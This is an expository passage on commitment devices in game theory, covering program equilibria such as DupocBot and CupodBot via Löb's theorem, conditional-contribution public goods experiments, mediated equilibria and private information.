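It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Before the hunt, the players have several rounds in which they may give up actions, losing a small amount of payoff each time, or renounce the right to make further commitments. The commitment phase ends when no player who can still give up an action does so.

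This removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. If Column commits to hare, Row will hunt hare anyway, so making the same commitment would only lower Row's payoff. If only one player is going to commit, that player would rather commit to stag, since the other will see this and follow. If nobody commits but both expect to hunt hare, either can commit to stag and get almost 4 instead of 2, because committing reduces the payoff only slightly. That leaves only the outcome in which both hunt stag, and neither has to commit to reach it, because having the option is enough.

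The cost is essential because, if commitments were free, both players could commit to hare at the same time, and neither would gain by doing anything else. In larger games, the players might also give up only the action needed for the best outcome and keep others to punish each other with. Dutta and Ishii rule this out for games of pure coordination and for a class of games that includes the stag hunt, assuming that players don't randomize over their commitments. Their procedure would not help in the prisoner's dilemma.

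Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, claims a much broader guarantee, for any number of players. In each round of negotiation, the players take turns proposing their own strategies, then take turns voting on the whole set of proposals. If everyone accepts, the proposals become binding. If anyone refuses, the players go on to the next round, and if the last round fails, they play without commitments.

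In the cap game, one round is enough. Suppose Row proposes to cooperate. If Column proposes to defect, Row will refuse, and both will get 1. Column therefore proposes to cooperate, and both accept. In general, an extra round can't hurt anyone, because any player can veto the proposals and return to what would have happened with one round fewer. Xiong shows that if that fallback is inefficient, the extra round makes everyone strictly better off. With finitely many outcomes, this can happen only finitely often, so a long enough negotiation must end in an efficient outcome.

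Each player proposes a definite strategy, but it binds only if everyone else accepts, so these commitments are unconditional only in form and amount to a contract. The full guarantee also assumes that players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes that someone else ranks differently. When players move simultaneously, the game without commitments may have several equilibria, and Xiong needs further assumptions. One version imposes a severe penalty on everybody if the negotiation fails. In another, which has no such penalty, Xiong shows only that some equilibrium is efficient, and a single vote in favour in the last round makes the proposals binding on all. Players are not free to decline in either version. Xiong marked the manuscript "preliminary and incomplete", and no journal appears to have published it under that title.

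The procedures of Arieli and colleagues and of Xiong can guarantee efficiency partly because they consider fewer outcomes. Both use only definite actions and call an outcome efficient if no other definite outcome is better for everyone. In fight-or-relinquish, the fight that gives each player 2 is efficient in this sense. If Row moves first, no commitment by Column can hold Row below 2, so Row fights, and so does Column. The devices of Kalai and colleagues can support a lottery worth 5 to each player in this game, but they cannot prevent the fight.

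## Programs that read each other

A commitment device has to examine the opponent's device and respond to it. Computer programs can do this because one program can read another's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs the player's strategy in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

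Preston McAfee described such a game in a 1984 working paper, as did J. V. Howard (1988) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. (This is not the Nigel Howard who studied metagames.) Ariel Rubinstein discussed the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium*. He had in mind software that acts for people online, such as the programs that bid for users in eBay auctions.

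Howard started from an older argument that Row should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because Row and Column are equally rational and in the same position, so Column will make the same choice as Row. The argument has a gap in the ordinary game, because Row's choice doesn't influence Column's. In a program game, Row's choice can influence Column's, because Column's program can respond to a change in Row's program.

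### Cooperating with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all proposed essentially the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

This program is a software version of the flexible lawyer. If both players submit it, the two texts match and both get 2 in the cap game. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

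The program avoids circularity because it compares texts and doesn't have to work out what the opponent's program will do. Comparing two finite texts always finishes. A program can refer to its own text even though it can't contain a complete copy of itself. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer that runs the programs holds both files, so the program only needs an instruction to compare them. Programmers can also write a program that reconstructs its own text from a partial copy.

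Tennenholtz generalized the construction to other games. The players choose a pair of mixed strategies that gives each at least their minmax payoff. Both then submit the same program, which plays its owner's part if the programs match and otherwise holds the opponent to its minmax payoff. Every individually rational payoff that the players can reach by randomizing independently is therefore a program equilibrium payoff.

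### Programs compared with commitment devices

Programs fit the definition of commitment devices because each pair of programs determines what both players do. But a device in a voluntary device space must treat all uncommitted opponents alike, whereas a program can distinguish "always cooperate" from "always defect", so a program game lacks private play.

Tennenholtz's programs can output mixed strategies, which limits the advantage of reading an opponent's code. In matching pennies, a program can read that the opponent's program always shows heads and choose the winning reply. But if the opponent's program outputs "heads with probability ½", the coin is tossed only after both programs have finished, so reading the code gives no advantage. Each player in a two-player game can therefore still secure the minmax payoff by submitting a program that outputs a suitable mixed strategy.

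The other difference is when the players randomize, which has a large effect on what they can achieve. In the game with fighting options, suppose each player's program relinquishes with probability *p* and otherwise picks a style by tossing a fair coin. As in fight-or-relinquish, each player's expected payoff is then 2 + 6*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3⅛ (at *p* = ⅜).

At this maximum, both players fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time, so they waste much of the prize. Kalai and colleagues compare this 3⅛ with the 5 that each player can get with their devices. (If both always fight in style A and relinquish with suitably different probabilities, each can get about 3.14, which is hardly better.)

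Unlike a device, a program can output a mixed strategy. This makes punishment simpler, since a program can respond to a deviation by tossing a coin to choose between the two styles. But the two programs toss their coins separately, so they can't arrange for exactly one player to relinquish. In the universal device space, a jointly controlled lottery settles both actions with a single draw.

Programs could use the same method. Each player would submit a program containing a random number, and each program would check that the two texts are identical apart from these numbers, add the numbers, and play its part in the cell that the sum selects. The gap between 3⅛ and 5 therefore arises because Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, not because of a limit on what programs can do. He leaves random choices among programs for later study.

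### The problem with exact copies

If Row adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) to the program that cooperates with exact copies of itself, the two players' texts no longer match and both programs defect. Each player gets 1 instead of 2, even though both wanted to cooperate and their programs work in the same way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is.

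In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out that a population of such programs would split into groups that defect against each other. A program could instead carry a list of approved opponents, but then its author would have to identify all suitable partners in advance. Nakayama generalized Howard's program to recognize similar programs as well as exact copies.

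It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does, however the other's code is written. This brings back the circularity, because each program's behaviour may then depend on the other's. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, look for fixed points, but as with Bastianello and Ismail's rules, there may be several or none. Two other approaches, one in which programs simulate their opponents and one in which they search for proofs about them, avoid this difficulty.

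### Simulating the opponent

If two programs each run the other to predict what it will do, and then copy the result, neither ever finishes. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

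When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending without starting another. If ε is 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average, and the chance that it goes beyond 100 levels is about 0.6%. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, the one above it copies this, and so on up to the top. Both programs therefore cooperate with certainty, even though ε is small. They would also cooperate if the players had chosen different values of ε or written their programs in different styles.

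An opponent that always defects gets 3 when Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 1 when it runs the simulation. The defector's expected payoff is

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

or 1.1 if ε is 0.05. This is less than the 2 from cooperating as long as ε is below ½.

The same holds for opponents that sometimes cooperate. In the cap game, a player gets 1, minus 1 for cooperating, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. If the opponent's program cooperates with probability *c*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. The opponent therefore expects

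1 − *c* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*.

If ε is below ½, this increases with *c* and reaches its maximum of 2 at *c* = 1. No program can do better against Oesterheld's program than one that always cooperates with it, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. In the cap game, the comparison is exact if the discount factor δ equals 1 − ε. Defecting forever against tit-for-tat then yields a discounted average of 1 + 2ε per round, and the threshold of ½ for δ becomes a threshold of ½ for ε. Oesterheld uses the comparison to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single play.

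However, the program loses a little to defectors, and it cooperates with programs that would cooperate regardless, although defecting against them would give it a higher payoff. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) propose a broader class of simulating programs and prove a folk theorem for the case in which both programs can read the same random sequence. Without a shared sequence, simulating programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact copies can, but they still support many and don't depend on matching texts.

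### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A program can also reason about its opponent's code without running it. To do this, it needs a formal proof system, with axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check whether a text is a valid proof. A common choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because one can encode programs as numbers.

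Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DupocBot, a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. It checks every text of up to *k* characters for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. The search always ends because there are only finitely many texts to check.

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it. The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on. This looks like an endless regress that no proof of limited length could complete. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty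 what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

In fact, they cooperate if *k* is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem then says that the system can prove P itself. In symbols, where □P means that there is a proof of P:

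if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

A system like Peano arithmetic can prove that it is reliable about a statement P only if it can also prove P. This is surprising because the assumption seems to be only that the system is reliable about P.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to a version of DupocBot with no limit on the length of proofs. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument has four steps:

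1. If there is a proof of A, the second program finds it and cooperates. So □A implies B, and by the same reasoning □B implies A.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate would contain a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate.
3. The proof system can verify steps 1 and 2 from the programs' code. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
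4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The regress disappears because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 2 they do cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This statement is Ψ itself, so the reasoning so far is a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

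If the length of proofs is limited, one also has to show that the proofs are short enough for the programs to find. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that guarantees this for sufficiently large *k*.

DupocBots can cooperate without having the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different proof systems. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that DupocBot can also cooperate with Oesterheld's simulating program. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Players therefore don't have to agree in advance on whether to use simulation or proof.

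The main practical drawback is the amount of computation the search takes, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try promising proofs first. If it starts with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, it finishes in a fraction of a second against another DupocBot. This makes the search manageable against opponents that the program's author anticipated, but against others the program needs a good way to find proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explores a different approach, in which language models read and write the programs.

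### Giving the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only against opponents that will defect against it. Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other. The proof is the same as the one that two DupocBots cooperate, with the actions exchanged. A proof that both CupodBots defect would make both of them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

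CupodBot's choice also depends on the limit on proof length. If it can check only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

With the payoffs of the cap game and a large enough limit, the programs do as follows against each other:

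| | DupocBot | CupodBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two DupocBots are in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always defect. But DupocBot isn't weakly dominant, because always defecting earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator, while DupocBot earns 2. The flexible lawyer doesn't have this weakness, since it defects against every unrepresented opponent.

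Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid wasting cooperation in this way. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. A DupocBot without a length limit passes both tests, and so does another PrudentBot.

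The test with a third program is necessary because DupocBot and an unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with a program that provably cooperates with them. Such a program can't tell them apart by proving things only about how they treat it. But no program is best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it alone and cooperates with all others.

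Critch and colleagues think the comparison between DupocBot and CupodBot may hold lessons for institutions that can inspect each other's rules and staff. If each institution's policy is to cooperate once it is confident that the other will, a signed statement predicting cooperation could bring it about without a contract to enforce it. If each institution's policy is instead to cooperate until it is confident that the other will defect, greater openness could lead both to defect. This extension is speculative, because Löb's theorem is about formal proofs, and organizations' policies can rarely be translated into axioms. Barasz and colleagues say applying their own results to governments and companies would not be straightforward.

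### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as in the table. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects.

However, the mirror image is imperfect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code doesn't exchange them in its proof system. If the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection. One program's search could then succeed while the other's fails.

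In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved the problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by building a proof system that treats both actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then produces another valid proof of the same length.

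Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate with it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout gives an equally long proof that DupocBot will defect against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot is looking for. The converse also holds, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

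This holds for every length limit *k*, whereas the results based on Löb's theorem hold only for large *k*. The argument settles the question for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues constructed, but doesn't apply to a system that treats the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and statements themselves, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agents' proofs, but they should check that ten basic definitions, such as the one for the length of a proof, mean what they are supposed to mean.

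Critch and colleagues also described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large *k*, it defects against every opponent. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also yields a proof of the statement it is looking for. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This result settles another of Critch and colleagues' open problems, because it implies that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they meet.

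### Proving that a search will fail

Some cases remain open because one program would have to prove that another program's search fails. One example is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that the other program will find nothing among all proofs of up to *k* symbols. A proof that checked these one by one would be far longer than *k* symbols.

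Nobody knows whether there is a shorter way to prove this. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction of up to *n* symbols. If DupocBot finds a short enough proof, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and the other program gets 0.

PrudentBot faces the same difficulty. To prove that a DupocBot would defect against an unconditional defector, it has to prove that the DupocBot's search would fail. Barasz and colleagues deal with this by letting PrudentBot run its second test in a stronger proof system, which adds the axiom that the first system is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that uses a single system with a limit on proof length. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on whether the required proofs are short enough. A PrudentBot that someone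 could run may therefore fail to cooperate with its copy, even though the unlimited version succeeds.

These uncertainties have had little effect on which programs spread in simulations. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional ones, and let the more successful ones become more common. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator lost 1 and mutual defection gave each player 0. When they assumed that proofs of failed searches are too long to find, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% did. DupocBot is the only program that both players choose with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game.

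Unlike the folk theorems, the simulations give a reason to expect the cooperative equilibrium. But the result depends on which programs are available at the start and on whether they can read each other's code in full. When Duclaux and colleagues let programs learn only part of their opponent's identity, full cooperation required a minimum level of transparency.

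## Three or more players

The commitment folk theorem is about two players. With more players, anyone who declines to commit faces several opponents, who may be able to coordinate against them. One refusal can also spoil an agreement for everybody, and several players may abandon one together.

### Punishing a player jointly

Kalai and colleagues note that their theorem extends to any number of players if those who punish a deviator can correlate their actions. To see why correlation matters, suppose a thief chooses between a north gate and a south gate, and each of two guards chooses one to watch. They catch the thief only if both watch the gate the thief chose. The thief gets a payoff of 4 for getting through and 0 otherwise.

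If each guard tosses a private coin, both will be at the thief's gate a quarter of the time, so the thief's expected payoff is 3. The guards cannot push this lower by randomizing independently. If they go north with probabilities *p* and *q*, they catch a thief at the north gate with probability *pq* and a thief at the south gate with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is at most 1/4, and the thief can choose that gate.

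If the guards share a coin toss and always go to the same gate, they catch the thief half the time, and the thief's expected payoff is only 2. The thief's minmax payoff is therefore 3 if the guards must act independently and 2 if they can correlate their choices. Guards who correlate can deter the thief from leaving any agreement worth at least 2 to the thief.

The guards don't need a public coin, because their devices can run a jointly controlled lottery. For example, each device can specify a target and, for every player who might drop out, a joint punishment. If only the thief's device fails to match, the guards' devices add their two random numbers. Both select north if the fractional part of the sum is below ½ and south otherwise. No device available to the thief can respond to these numbers, so the thief cannot tell where the guards will be.

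As a result, the right to stay uncommitted protects a player less than it does in a two-player game. The thief can count on a payoff of 3 without devices, but only 2 once the guards can commit jointly, even though the device space is voluntary.

### One refusal, or one free rider

A public good benefits everyone, including people who don't contribute to it. Suppose three players have 10 points each, and each player either keeps them all or contributes them all. Every contribution gives 6 points to each of the three players. A contributor gives up 10 points and gets 6 back, so contributing loses 4 points whatever the others do. Each player ends up with 10 points if nobody contributes and 18 if everybody does.

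Under an all-or-nothing rule, a committed player contributes only if both other players have made the same commitment. Under a threshold rule, one other committed player is enough. Players without a commitment keep their points.

| Players who commit | All-or-nothing rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 18 each | 18 each |
| Two | 10 each | 12 each for those two, 22 for the third |
| One or none | 10 each | 10 each |

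With the all-or-nothing rule, all three players committing is an equilibrium, because a player who refuses gets 10 instead of 18. The refusal also lowers the other two players' payoffs by 8 each. Those two could get 12 each by contributing as a pair, but their rule prevents it.

This makes the rule fragile in large groups, where somebody may refuse by mistake or because the good is worth nothing to them. If each person independently commits with 95% probability, a group of three succeeds 86% of the time and a group of twenty 36%.

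The threshold rule survives a refusal, which is why it invites one. If two players have committed, the third gets 22 by staying out and 18 by joining. In equilibrium, two players commit and one rides free, and each player would like to be the free rider. If they have no way to settle who it will be, they may randomize. Suppose each of the other two commits with probability *q*. Committing gains a player 2 if exactly one of the others has committed and loses 4 if both have, so the expected gain is

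2 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 4*q*² = 4*q*(1 − 2*q*).

This is zero when *q* is ½. In that equilibrium each player expects 13 points, and half the time nobody contributes at all.

### Experiments with conditional contributions

Players need not use the same threshold. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested a procedure in which each member of a group of five names a number *k* from 0 to 5, meaning "I contribute if at least *k* others do." A 0 is an unconditional contribution, and a 5 is a refusal. A computer picks the largest set of contributors in which every contributor's condition is met. If the numbers are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the first three players contribute.

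These offers depend on other players' contributions, not on their commitments. They can't contradict each other as "match" and "do the opposite" can, because no offer makes a player withdraw when others contribute more. When several outcomes are consistent with the offers, the computer's rule determines which one occurs.

The points were the same as in the three-player example, so five contributors get 30 each. Nash equilibrium predicts very little, since it allows any number of contributors except one. Reischmann therefore assumed that, over repeated play, players switch only to offers that don't reduce their current payoff and avoid offers that could leave them contributing and worse off than they are now.

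Suppose three of five players contribute and two refuse. Each contributor gets 18 and each refuser gets 28. A refuser can safely switch to "I contribute if all four others do," because that offer takes effect only if everyone contributes, in which case each player gets 30. If both refusers switch, all five contribute. Early proposals in Kalai and Samet's repeated contract negotiations are similarly free of risk.

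If four players contribute, the fifth gets 34 and has no reason to join. The theory therefore predicts that groups will settle on four or five contributors. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient if the players cannot pay each other.

Reischmann's 195 subjects, mostly students in Heidelberg, played in fixed groups for 20 periods. Some groups used conditional offers, while others could only contribute or keep their points. In one version, everybody benefited equally from contributions and knew it. In the other, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the public good, and players knew only their own situation. Over the last ten periods, the players who benefited contributed at these rates:

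| | Conditional offers | Plain contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit | 81% | 53% |

Both differences are statistically significant at the 1% level, although the first row compares only eight groups with seven. Repetition alone cannot explain them, because the groups with plain contributions also stayed together for 20 periods. When everyone benefited, contributions started at similar levels under both procedures, then fell in the groups with plain contributions and rose in the groups with conditional offers.

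The theory predicted well which outcomes groups would settle on. Reischmann counted a group as settled if at least four of its last five outcomes were the same. Fourteen of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled, all of them on efficient outcomes. Of the 19 groups with plain contributions, eight settled, four of them on inefficient outcomes.

The theory was much better at predicting the efficient outcomes than at predicting how players would reach them. Over 90% of offers didn't reduce the player's payoff given what the others had just done, but only 41% in the first version and 53% in the second also avoided the risk of contributing at a loss. Players showed little sign of learning to avoid this risk. The efficient outcomes are therefore weak evidence for the adjustment process that Reischmann proposed.

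When some players might not benefit, cooperation also collapsed at the end, more sharply than with plain contributions. Some players tried to free-ride in the final periods, and under conditional offers a single withdrawal can cancel several contributions. Some groups had not yet reached a stable arrangement, so their members had a reason to withdraw. When more than one did, contributions usually broke down entirely.

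*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) likewise reports that all stable outcomes fit the prediction. In the experiment in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019), players could also choose how much to give, with offers of the form "I will contribute *x* units if the total is *y*." Almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players knew each other's benefits. Contributions were again significantly higher than without conditions.

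### Handing the move to a mediator

In these experiments, a computer carried out the players' offers. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies a more general arrangement in which players may let a mediator move for them. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for every possible set of players who delegate to it, and may use a lottery. It can't change the payoffs or force anyone to delegate.

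If the mediator's plan depends only on who has delegated, the result is a voluntary device space with one device, "delegate", in addition to the neutral ones. Under the all-or-nothing rule, for example, the mediator contributes for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise keeps the points of those who did. Unlike a complete device space, a mediator offers only one plan.

In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example in which the plan needs a lottery. In a three-player version, each player must send a computing job to one of two machines. The fast machine causes no delay if it has one or two jobs, but delays each job by 1 if it has three. The slow machine always causes a delay of 1.1. Each player does better on the fast machine whatever the others do, so all three use it and each has a delay of 1.

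A mediator can pick one player at random to use the slow machine, which reduces the expected delay to 1.1/3, or about 0.37. If one player refuses to delegate, the mediator sends the other two jobs to the fast machine, and the player who refused faces a delay of at least 1. Everyone therefore prefers to delegate. As in fight-or-relinquish, suggestions alone would not work.

This lottery works because the players are interchangeable. As Davis and colleagues explain, a theorem by Monderer and Tennenholtz implies that a mediator can achieve the lowest total delay whenever all jobs are the same size. If two jobs differ in size and delay is proportional to load, total delay, weighted by job size, can be up to 21% above the minimum even in the best mediated equilibrium. With more general delays and unequal jobs, a mediator sometimes cannot improve on the best ordinary Nash equilibrium.

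Punishing a refuser can also hurt the players who delegated. The 2021 paper *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* illustrates this with a choice of restaurants, where a punishing mediator sends all the delegating players to the refuser's restaurant to crowd it. The paper proposes a milder mediator, which acts only in ways that leave no delegating player worse off. In the public goods game, such a mediator would have the two remaining players contribute, and they would get 12 each. But the refuser would get 22, so this mediator has the same problem as the threshold rule.

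### Agreements that groups can abandon

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, which can be a very weak test in a larger group. Suppose three people divide 6 units of money by majority vote. Each names a division, and if at least two name the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If all three name the same division, no single player can change the result. Every division is therefore an equilibrium, even one that gives all 6 units to one person, although the other two could vote together to take the money for themselves.

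In 1959, Aumann proposed a stronger test called strong equilibrium, in which no group of players, including the group of all players, can make all its members better off by switching strategies together. Few games have a strong equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because both players would gain by switching together from its only Nash equilibrium to cooperation.

A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium in which everyone delegates to the mediator. The all-or-nothing mediator in the public goods game produces one. Two players who leave together can get at most 12 each, because the mediator then doesn't contribute the third player's points, and no outcome gives all three more than 18. Nobody delegating and everyone keeping their points is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because all three would gain by delegating together.

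The stronger test thus rules out the bad equilibrium that the folk theorem allows. But it assumes that players can organize a joint switch whenever all of them would gain, which may be hard for a large group. It also counts some switches that would not last, such as a joint switch to cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston therefore proposed a weaker test, which *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* describes. This test considers only joint switches from which no smaller part of the group would want to switch again.

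No mediator can produce a strong equilibrium in the voting game. However the mediator divides the 6 units, some pair of players gets at most 4 in total. These two can withdraw and vote to split all 6 between themselves so that each gains. Two votes are enough, so the mediator cannot stop them through the third player's vote.

Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, reports that a symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, has a strong mediated equilibrium that achieves the highest total payoff if the game is "balanced". Roughly, this means that the payoffs can be shared so that no group could do better by itself. The voting game is not balanced, since for every division some pair could do better.

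If only groups of up to *k* players can deviate together, a symmetric game with *n* players has a suitable equilibrium whenever *k*! = 1 × 2 × … × *k* divides *n*. Otherwise it may or may not have one. For pairs, the condition is that *n* is even, so three voters don't meet it. With four voters, three must agree to pass a division. A mediator can protect equal shares against any pair by casting the other two votes for a division that gives the pair nothing. Tennenholtz observes that Israel's parliament has 120 members, or 5!, so the result would cover groups of up to five in any symmetric game its members played.

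### Mediators with more power

A mediator can do more if it sees the actions of players who don't delegate. In the gate example, a mediator that acted for both guards and could see the thief's choice would send them to the correct gate every time. The thief, who could guarantee 3 against independent guards and 2 against correlated ones, would get 0. Such a mediator violates private play, as did the device that copied an uncommitted player's coin in matching pennies.

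Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Group Dominant Strategies*, report that informed mediators can produce strong equilibria in a much larger class of games. In these games, all players have the same actions, and players who choose the same action get the same payoff. The outcome makes the worst-off player as well off as possible.

A strong equilibrium rules out profitable group deviations only when everyone outside the group delegates. Under the all-or-nothing mediator, if one player refuses to delegate, the other two do better by withdrawing and contributing as a pair, which gives them 12 each instead of 10. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz look for plans under which no group would gain by withdrawing, whatever the remaining players do. They prove that an informed mediator can achieve this in the same class of games if it can also promise payments, and that it never has to pay as long as everyone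 delegates.

In the public goods game, the mediator doesn't need to see the players' actions. It can promise that if exactly one player refuses to delegate, it will pay the other two 2 points each, without contributing on their behalf. Those two then get 12 each, as much as they would get by contributing as a pair, and the refuser gets only 10. This compensates them for the refusal without rewarding the refuser. If all three delegate, each gets 18 and the mediator pays nothing. If one refuses, the mediator must pay 4 points, so the players must believe that it can and will pay.

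## Private information

In every game so far, the players knew what each outcome was worth to everyone, but in practice they often don't. A seller rarely knows the most that a buyer would pay, for example, and a government may not know how strong a rival's army is. A Bayesian game models this by giving each player a type, which stands for whatever that player alone knows. The types are drawn at random with probabilities that everyone knows, and each player learns only their own type before acting. A plan for what the players will do given each combination of types is incentive compatible if no player would gain by acting as if they had a different type while everyone else acts according to their true type.

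Kalai and colleagues note that players in games with private information might commit either before or after learning their types. If they commit afterwards, a player's choice of commitment device can convey information, but a player who has received bad news may refuse to commit.

### Choosing a device as a message

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the first effect with a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place, player 2 lives at the second, and nobody lives at the third. Each player knows whether the treasure is where they live. Digging takes two people, and each player must choose where to go without communicating with the other.

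Their best plan is for each to stay home if the treasure is there and otherwise go to the other player's home. They then meet at the treasure if it is at either home but not if it is at the third place, so they succeed with probability ⅔. No other plan does better, because a player whose home doesn't have the treasure can only guess between the other two places. Each player therefore reaches the treasure at most ⅔ of the time.

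Now suppose each player can choose between two devices. The stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. They meet at the treasure every time, because the flexible device responds to the other player's choice, which reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home.

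This works only because the players choose their devices after learning whether the treasure is at home. If they had to choose between the same two devices beforehand, each pair of devices would send them to at most one common place, and they would succeed at most a third of the time.

### Forges's theorem

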